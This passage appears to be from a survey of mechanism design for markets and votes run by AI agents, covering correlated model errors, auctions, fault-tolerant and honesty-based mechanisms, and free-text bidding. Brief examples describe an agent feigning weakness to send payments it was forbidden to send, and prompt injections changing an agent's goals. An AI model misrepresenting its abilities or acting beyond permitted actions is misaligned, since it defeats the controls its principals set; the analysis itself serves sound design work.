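Even when agents have different owners, their choices may not be independent. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 301 people and 16 language models to name things such as a city, a colour or a month. In one version of the task, participants just gave an answer. In the second, they were promised a reward for giving the same answer as another participant, and in the third, for giving a different one.

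They measured how often two independent answers matched. A model that outputs "Paris" 70% of the time and "Tokyo" 30% would match a copy of itself 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two models paired at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Give the same answer | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Give a different answer | 4% | 27% | 8% |

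The first row shows baseline similarity, and the changes from it show how participants responded to the reward. Copies of a model matched 14 percentage points more often when the reward was for matching and 31 points less often when it was not. Part of the decrease may be due to an instruction to think thoroughly, which appeared only in the prompts with rewards. When the researchers added this instruction to the first task, the match rate fell to 45%.

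In the third task, the models' written reasoning mostly discussed obscure options rather than obvious ones, but copies often chose the same one. Copies matched less often, only 12% of the time, when the researchers had each model list up to 100 answers and then pick one at random. Telling the models that they faced an identical copy reduced the match rate in the original task by just two percentage points.

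The results also varied widely between models, all from 2025 or earlier. When rewarded for differing, copies of DeepSeek-R1 matched 11% of the time and copies of Gemma 3 27B matched 93%.

Agents face a similar problem when several equally good items are for sale and each bidder needs only one. If all the agents bid on the same item, its price rises while the other items sell cheaply or not at all. Similarity helps when agents need to agree on a standard or a meeting place, though it could also help sellers coordinate on a high price.

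### Shared errors in votes and auctions

Suppose three voters are each right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is 64.8% when p is 0.6. If they always make the same errors, the majority is right only 60% of the time. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found nearly the same figures for trading signals from language models. The majority was right only 59.9% of the time, whereas independent errors would have made it right 64.9% of the time.

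A standard formula converts n correlated voters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences were related. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9/4.13, or about 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never bring the total above 2.6.

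The majority was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single model (71.8%). If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Weighting the more accurate models more heavily hardly helped.

In an election, voters may want different things, so the majority has no right answer to find. Shared errors still matter if they favour one side. Suppose 5,200 of 10,000 principals prefer A and 4,800 prefer B. If each agent has an independent 10% chance of voting against its principal's preference, A can expect 5,160 votes and will almost certainly win. But if a shared bias makes 10% of the agents for A's supporters vote for B, and the other agents make no errors, A gets 4,680 votes and loses.

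In a second-price auction where bidders know their own values, truthful bidding remains optimal no matter how similar the rivals are. Shared errors can even help the item go to the bidder who values it most. Suppose Alder values an item at 100 and a rival values it at 95. If only Alder's agent bids 10% too low, it bids 90 and loses. If both agents bid 10% too low, Alder wins with 90 against 85.5, but the seller receives 85.5 instead of the 95 that truthful bids would bring.

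The assumption of independence matters more when bidders have to estimate what an item is worth. Suppose it is worth 50 to everyone, and each of three dealers' agents is equally likely to estimate 40 or 60. If their errors are independent, the highest estimate averages 57.5, so the agents break even in a first-price auction by bidding 7.5 below their estimates. If they share a model and always make the same error, the highest estimate averages only 50. If they still bid 7.5 below their estimates to allow for the winner's curse, the seller receives on average 7.5 less than the item is worth.

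Shared errors also make an independent estimate more valuable. Suppose the three dealers bid their estimates in a second-price auction and a fourth dealer knows that the item is worth 50. The fourth dealer gains 10 whenever all three rivals bid 40. This happens one time in eight if the rivals' errors are independent and half the time if they are shared, so shared errors raise the fourth dealer's average gain from 1.25 to 5.

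Some evidence suggests that models' estimates are this closely related. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Forecasting an event differs from valuing an item, but an agent bidding on an oil field or a company's shares has to do both.

### Identity checks, entry costs and different models

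Identity checks are the most direct defence against false names, and an organiser does not need to check everyone. Conitzer's *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness* proposed checking only the reports that could be part of a profitable attack. If A leads B by 60 votes to 40, the organiser checks 41 of A's voters. If they are all different people, A has more real supporters than B has votes. In the VCG example, the organiser would check both names that bid 9. The attacker could prove its identity for only one of them, and that name would lose on its own.

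A marketplace can require such checks for entry. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish shared environments with agreed rules from open ones with no central authority, where nobody can impose this requirement. Tests that tell people from software don't help in either environment, because the legitimate participants are software too.

Entry fees can deter the use of multiple names without identifying owners, but they can also drive out honest participants. The attacker in the VCG example gains 6 by using two names, so a fee would have to exceed 3 per name to deter that attack. The honest bidder gains only 2 when the attacker bids truthfully under one name, so it would lose money by paying that fee. Charging only for additional names would avoid this, but the organiser would need to know which names belonged to the same owner.

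Neither remedy makes agents with different owners more independent. Using different models helps with some tasks, as it did when Ballestero and colleagues rewarded different answers, but it does less to reduce shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Principals who each choose one of the best available models may therefore get less diversity than they would expect from the number of brands.

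Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With independent random rankings, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. All the employers used the same job description, so some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, and shared errors may not explain the whole difference.

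Similar judgements can also benefit applicants. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) found that when employers share an algorithm, they hire worse applicants, but more applicants get their first choice. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2026) proved that the outcome can come close to the best possible if employers that share an algorithm deliberately pursue different candidates. But employers generally can't learn from their own records which candidates their rivals are pursuing, so the hiring platform has to tell them.

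## Mechanisms that tolerate faulty or manipulated participants

Clock auctions, safety descriptions, randomised auctions, input cleaning and price limits make agents' errors rarer or less harmful. Some errors remain, and a designer usually cannot tell which agents will make them or which agents an outsider controls. The guarantees a designer can still offer depend on how the participants fail.

### Small gains from lying, large losses from error

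A mechanism is approximately incentive-compatible if no participant can gain more than a small amount, ε, by misreporting. In the notation used earlier,

u(f(r, s), v) ≤ u(f(v, s), v) + ε for every v, r and s.

With ε = 0, this is strategy-proofness. The weaker condition is useful where strategy-proofness is impossible or impractical, since few participants will search for a lie that gains them very little. But it limits only what a participant can gain, not the harm done by one that isn't trying to gain anything.

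Suppose three bidders in a second-price auction have values drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and one bidder's agent always bids 1 by mistake. That agent wins every time, so the item goes to someone who values it at 0.5 on average, instead of 0.75. The average payoff for each of the other two bidders falls from 0.083 to zero. Truthful bidding is still optimal for everyone, so ε is zero. The faulty agent's principal loses an average of 0.167 per auction, while the seller's average revenue rises from 0.5 to 0.667, which gives the seller little reason to fix the problem.

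Researchers in distributed computing use a stricter condition. *Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults* (2021) defines an equilibrium as t-immune if up to t faulty players cannot affect the others' expected payoffs. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) also requires that the members of a coalition cannot all gain more than ε, even with the faulty players' help. A second-price auction is not immune to even one faulty bidder, and neither is almost any other sale of a scarce item, because a buyer who takes the item by mistake leaves nothing for the others.

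A more realistic goal is to limit the damage. Using the median does this for budgets. In the earlier example, five agents wanted 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90, and the median was 30. If any one of them submits an arbitrary number, the result stays between 20 and 60. With two faulty agents, it stays between 10 and 90. If the mechanism used the average instead, a single agent could push the result arbitrarily high. The median's drawback is that agents can state their ideal budget but not how strongly they feel about it.

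### Up to k faulty participants

Eliaz (2002), in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, asked which goals a designer can achieve when up to k of n participants may do anything. Nobody knows which participants are faulty or how many there are, only that there are at most k. Faulty participants may be confused or malicious, so the theory also covers manipulated agents.

Eliaz's equilibrium assigns each participant i an action aᵢ* that is optimal whatever the faulty participants do. For every set M of up to k others,

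uᵢ(aᵢ*, a*_R, a_M) ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ, a*_R, a_M) for every aᵢ and every a_M,

where R is the remaining participants, who play as recommended, and a_M is whatever the members of M do. With k = 0 this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and with k = n − 1 it requires a dominant strategy.

Truthful bidding in a second-price auction satisfies this condition for every k, but one overbid can give the item to a bidder who does not value it most. Eliaz therefore also required that the outcome remain one the designer wanted when any k participants depart from the equilibrium.

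A simplified version of one of Eliaz's mechanisms shows how this can work. Five charities decide which of them should get a donated van, and k is 1. Each charity wants the van for itself, but otherwise wants the neediest charity to have it. They all know that this is Charity A. Each names a recipient:

1. If at least four name the same charity, it gets the van.
2. If exactly three do, that charity still gets it, unless the other two agree on a charity outside their pair. In that case, their choice gets it.
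3. With less agreement than that, the donor usually keeps the van.

If everyone names A and one agent malfunctions, A still gets the van. A working agent could join the faulty one and overturn the decision, but only in favour of a third charity, which it ranks below A.

Eliaz proved that a designer can achieve a wide range of goals in this way if there are at least three participants and k is below n/2 − 1. That allows one faulty participant out of five, three out of ten or 48 out of 100. The goal must also meet two conditions. No veto power requires an outcome to be acceptable if all but one participant like it best. k-monotonicity requires that, when a change in preferences makes an outcome unacceptable, there is some alternative that at least k + 1 participants originally liked no better than that outcome. At least one of them must now prefer the alternative. A group of k + 1, which always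 includes a sound participant, can then challenge a false consensus.

The theory has serious limits. Participants must know each other's preferences, but bidders with private values do not. The mechanism may also have bad ordinary equilibria. If all five charities name B, none can change the result alone, so the mistake can persist when each expects the others to be sound. Eliaz argues that such an equilibrium is fragile because it depends on what participants believe about each other's faults. A mechanism built for one value of k may also not work for a smaller one.

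Choosing k is hard when participants share a model. Suppose the agents for D and E run on the same model, and an update makes both name C. They form the pair that can overturn the other three, so C gets the van. Independent errors would be less likely to match. A designer should therefore count how many participants a single bad update could affect, rather than how often a typical agent errs.

### Participants who may fail at the job

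An agent can report honestly and then fail to do the work. *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2002) studies contractors who know both their costs and their chances of success.

| Contractor | Cost of trying | Chance of success | Expected value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 50% | 75 |
| 2 | 100 | 100% | 110 |
| 3 | 60 | 90% | 129 |

Porter and colleagues choose the contractor with the highest expected surplus and make the payment depend on the result, because every contractor would claim to be certain of succeeding if the buyer chose the most reliable one and paid a fixed fee for success. Under their rule, contractor 3 wins. The best alternative is worth 110, so contractor 3 receives 210 − 110 = 100 if it succeeds and pays 110 if it fails. After its costs, it earns 19 on average.

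Suppose contractor 1 claims a 100% chance of success. It wins, but it receives 81 for a success and pays 129 for a failure, so it loses 54 on average. Reporting both cost and reliability truthfully is a dominant strategy.

The buyer bears no risk. It gets 110 whether contractor 3 succeeds or fails, and 129 if contractor 1 wins by exaggerating. This protection requires contractors to be able to pay large penalties, which may exclude small firms. The rule also assumes that contractors know their own chances of success. An overconfident agent would make the same exaggerated claim as contractor 1 in good faith, and its principal would lose the same 54. Porter and colleagues leave irrational participants to future work. They also prove that truthful reporting cannot always be a dominant strategy when one task depends on another, but they find a mechanism in which truthful reporting is an equilibrium.

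### One participant who prefers the truth

Even weakly honest participants can make a designer's job easier. *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals* (Dutta and Sen, 2011) defines a partially honest participant as one that tells the truth unless a lie would get it a better outcome.

Dutta and Sen proved that with at least three participants, a designer can achieve any goal that satisfies no veto power if at least one participant is partially honest, even without knowing which one. In their mechanism, each participant announces everyone's preferences, an outcome and a whole number. If all but one of them agree on the preferences and on a suitable outcome, the mechanism selects that outcome. Otherwise, whoever names the highest number chooses the outcome.

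If the five charities all falsely announce that B is the neediest, no single charity can change the result by switching to the truth, so an ordinary participant has no reason to switch. A partially honest one switches anyway, because telling the truth leaves it no worse off. The other four still agree on the lie, but now any of them could break the agreement, name the highest number and take the van, so the false consensus collapses.

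The result depends on everyone else acting rationally. Two faulty announcements are enough to start the contest over numbers, which works in a proof but would be poorly suited to a real market. Dutta and Sen, like Eliaz, assume that participants know each other's preferences. With only two participants, some goals cannot be achieved even if both are partially honest. *Direct Implementation* combines the two approaches and finds that a much simpler mechanism produces truthful announcements if there are at least five participants and all of them dislike pointless lies.

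The matching experiments give mixed evidence on whether models trained to be honest meet Dutta and Sen's condition. Lying could not help an agent under random serial dictatorship or top trading cycles, but agents were almost always honest only under random serial dictatorship. Those that lied may have believed that lying would help them, but a confused agent is no more useful to the designer than a dishonest one. The theorem needs only one reliable agent, so the condition can hold even if average honesty is low. It might fail because of the principals' instructions, however, since a principal could tell its agent to repeat whatever the others announce. A direct test would show an agent a false consensus that it cannot change and check whether it still reports the truth.

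### Agents that act as well as report

A bidder's part in an auction ends with its bid, but many agents keep acting after they report. The revelation principle described earlier let a designer consider only mechanisms in which participants report honestly. Bergemann and colleagues extended it to agents that also act. Their mechanism asks the agent for its type, meaning its preferences, abilities and information, and then recommends an action. Honesty and obedience together must be the agent's best plan:

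U(report t, obey) ≥ U(report t′, do d) for every type t′ that type t can claim to be and every action d it can take.

A mechanism that deters lying and disobedience separately may still fail to deter an agent from doing both. Suppose a firm tests an agent before letting it handle invoices. Weak agents can only draft payments, while strong ones can also send them. The firm forbids strong agents to send payments but has no such rule for weak ones, which can't send them anyway. A strong agent that wants to send payments gains nothing by admitting its strength, or by pretending to be weak and then only drafting. But it gains by pretending to be weak and then sending payments. The firm can prevent this by forbidding weak agents to send payments too, which doesn't restrict agents that really are weak.

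The example relies on partial verification, the assumption mentioned earlier that agents can understate their abilities but not overstate them. When agents report their abilities, the designer therefore only has to guard against understatement.

These results cover agents with unknown goals, provided their behaviour is coherent. For Bergemann and colleagues, "preferences" can be shorthand for choices stable enough to look as if the agent were maximising something, given its instructions, so the model need not literally want anything. They expect commercial pressure to make agents more coherent, but current agents often behave inconsistently. An agent that chooses a different product when the shop rearranges the page has no stable ranking of products, so a reward based on such a ranking may not work as intended.

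The theorem also guarantees only that the desired outcome is one equilibrium, and there may be others. Bergemann and colleagues leave preventing collusion to later work. Some of their strongest results assume that rewards are free and unlimited. That assumption may be reasonable for a developer training a model, but a firm that rents one can often do little more than allow or forbid actions.

A prompt injection can also change an agent's goal after the agent has reported its type. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) models agents whose goals, abilities and beliefs can change over time, and proves a revelation principle for them. The designer can use an agent's current behaviour to decide what it may do later.

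According to Tian, the designer has to give up some value to make the agent reveal what it knows, may have to give up more because the agent can make only certain false claims, and must also motivate actions that nobody can observe. In one of Tian's examples, the distortion caused by the agent's initial private information shrinks by a constant factor each period. If 80% remains from one period to the next, about a third is left after five. This gives designers a reason to restrict agents more at first. The value given up to motivate hidden actions need not shrink in the same way, so removing all the restrictions may never be optimal.

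### Do changing prompts defeat VCG auctions?

In a doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), Guo makes the more radical claim that VCG auctions fail for language models because a model's preferences depend on its prompt. Guo argues that obviously strategy-proof mechanisms that require only two steps of foresight mostly still work. If this were true, designers would have to abandon sealed second-price auctions, which are VCG auctions for one item.

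Guo's proof contains a sign error. Honesty is optimal in a VCG auction because participants pay for the loss they cause the others, but in the proof they receive that amount instead. In the printing-press auction, the seller would then pay Alder 80 to take the press. Birch could outbid Alder and receive 100 along with the press, so Birch would profit from lying. With the correct sign, the lie in Guo's proof always loses money.

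The conclusion also conflicts with the proposed remedy. Every obviously strategy-proof mechanism is also strategy-proof, and a clock auction gives truthful bidders the same result as a second-price auction. If a changing prompt made misstating one's value in a sealed bid profitable, dropping out of a clock auction at the wrong price would be equally profitable.

A misleading prompt can still do harm by giving an agent a false belief about what its principal wants. If the press is worth 100 to Alder and a prompt convinces its agent that it is worth 70, the agent will bid 70 in a sealed auction and drop out of a clock auction at 70. Neither format corrects the false belief, and a clock auction gives an outsider more chances to influence the agent before the auction ends.

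Guo's numbers are not strong evidence for the simpler mechanisms either. In the thesis, Guo estimates a 15.7% probability that GPT-4 violates obvious strategy-proofness. The estimate comes from general strategy games rather than the proposed kind of auction, and the newest models tested date from 2024. It also measures how often a model errs, whereas the ε of approximate incentive compatibility bounds how much an agent could gain by lying. If the error rate applied independently to each choice, an agent would make ten choices without an error only 18% of the time.

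The estimate includes the probability that a prompt reverses the model's preferences. Guo bounds this probability by T(σ/δ)², where T is the number of decision points, σ is how much prompts shift the model's values and δ is the smallest advantage of the honest choice. The proposed design rule sets T to at most 10 and σ/δ to at most 0.05, which caps the probability at 0.025. But the thesis reports probabilities of 0.031 for Llama 3 70B and 0.027 for Mixtral, so the rule cannot hold for these two models.

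*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* reaches a more cautious conclusion. In its second-price auction experiment, truthfulness depended on the model. The paper describes strategy-proofness in such auctions as real and provable, but narrower than people might assume.

### Bids as numbers or as free text

A designer can limit manipulation by restricting what participants may send. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2023) proposes auctions in which several parties' models write a text together, one token at a time. Each party sends only a bid, a single number that affects both the next token's probabilities and the payments. Suppose one advertiser's model gives the word "beach" a probability of 80% and another's gives it 30%. If the advertisers bid 3 and 1, and the auction weighted their models by these bids, the combined probability would be 67.5%.

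The designer needs to assume only that the parties can rank some pairs of probability distributions, and does not need to know exactly how much each party values every possible text. The models' probabilities are public, so each party reports only a bid. Because the bid is a number, it cannot carry a hidden instruction to other agents, though text from elsewhere can still influence the agent choosing the bid. The drawback is that a bidder cannot explain why it wants a particular word or add a condition.

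At the other extreme, Della Penna (2024), in *Natural Language Mechanisms via Self-Resolution with Foundation Models*, lets participants write whatever they like. A language model reads the reports, chooses the outcome and determines the payments. Honest reporting is an equilibrium under two conditions:

- The model must be good enough to choose outcomes whose expected value is close to the best possible, given honest reports.
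- Participants' information must overlap so much that a lie either makes the model's forecasts worse or conflicts noticeably with the other reports.

Participants must also care only about their payments. A supplier that wants to win the contract it is advising on does not qualify.

In Della Penna's example, X and Y are each 0 or 1, and the question is whether they differ. Three players receive hints about X and three about Y, and each hint is right two-thirds of the time. One hint alone provides no information about the answer, so nobody has a reason to trade in an ordinary prediction market. A model that reads all six hints can take the majority of each set of three, which is right 74.1% of the time, and combine the two majorities to get the right answer 61.6% of the time. That is better than the 50% expected from guessing, but Della Penna describes the players' combined information as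 enough to determine the answer "with high probability".

Suppose each player receives $100 if the model's answer is right. If everyone is honest, each expects $61.60. If one player reverses its hint, the model's accuracy falls to 54.5% and that player expects only $54.50, so no player gains by lying alone. But if all six reverse their hints, the model's estimates of X and Y both flip, which leaves its answer about whether they differ unchanged. Everyone again expects $61.60, so universal lying is also an equilibrium.

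If nobody ever observes the true answer, Della Penna instead proposes paying players according to how consistent the model rates their reports. This gives them a reason to write text that influences the model's judgement. The second condition rules out successful manipulation by assuming that the model detects lies, which a prompt injection is designed to prevent. Free text lets participants express much more, but also lets them attack the mechanism itself.

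### Separating advice from its evaluation

Della Penna's later paper, *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), tries to close this gap. An adviser's report may influence the decision, but not the evaluation that determines the adviser's pay. Suppose a firm asks several contractors how to move its computer systems:

1. The mechanism turns each report into a record of claims, forecasts and evidence.
2. The firm uses all the records to choose a contractor and a plan.
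3. It evaluates each contractor using evidence from outside that contractor's own report, such as hidden tests or later audits.
4. It then writes an explanation based on the decision and the evaluations.

In practice, some influence may leak through. Let ε now be the most that an adviser's report can change the probability of any set of evaluations, once the decision is fixed. Let L be the largest difference in pay that the evaluation can make, D the most the adviser could gain from influencing the decision, and γ what dishonesty would cost it if there were no leakage. Della Penna proved that honest advice remains optimal if

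γ > D + 2Lε.

Suppose γ is $20, L is $100 and D is $15. Multiplying all payments by the same factor increases γ and L but not D.

| Leakage ε | Payments multiplied by | γ | D + 2Lε | Condition met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | $20 | $25 | No |
| 0.05 | 2 | $40 | $35 | Yes |
| 0.12 | 2 | $40 | $63 | No |
| 0.12 | 10 | $200 | $255 | No |

Higher pay can outweigh an adviser's interest in the decision, but it cannot compensate for too much leakage, because it also increases the reward for influencing the evaluator. In this example, leakage must be below 0.1, which random audits can achieve. If the firm bases half of its evaluations on an independent reference that the report cannot affect, leakage of 0.12 falls to 0.06. With doubled payments, the right-hand side is then $39, just below γ.

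Overlapping information, which the 2024 mechanism needs to detect lies, can also weaken the incentive to be honest. If 100 advisers know roughly the same thing, one false report hardly changes the joint decision, so an adviser paid according to that decision loses almost nothing by lying. Evaluating each adviser against a record that leaves out its own report avoids this problem.

The main drawback is the need for audits and extra evaluations. When there are many possible evaluations, testing the evaluator from outside cannot reliably show that leakage is small, so Della Penna recommends designing the evaluator to limit the effect of any one report, for example by adding noise. That makes evaluations less precise. The method also does not prevent collusion or false identities. If the firm evaluates each adviser partly by comparing it with the others, an owner with two agents can use one agent's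 report to improve the other's evaluation.
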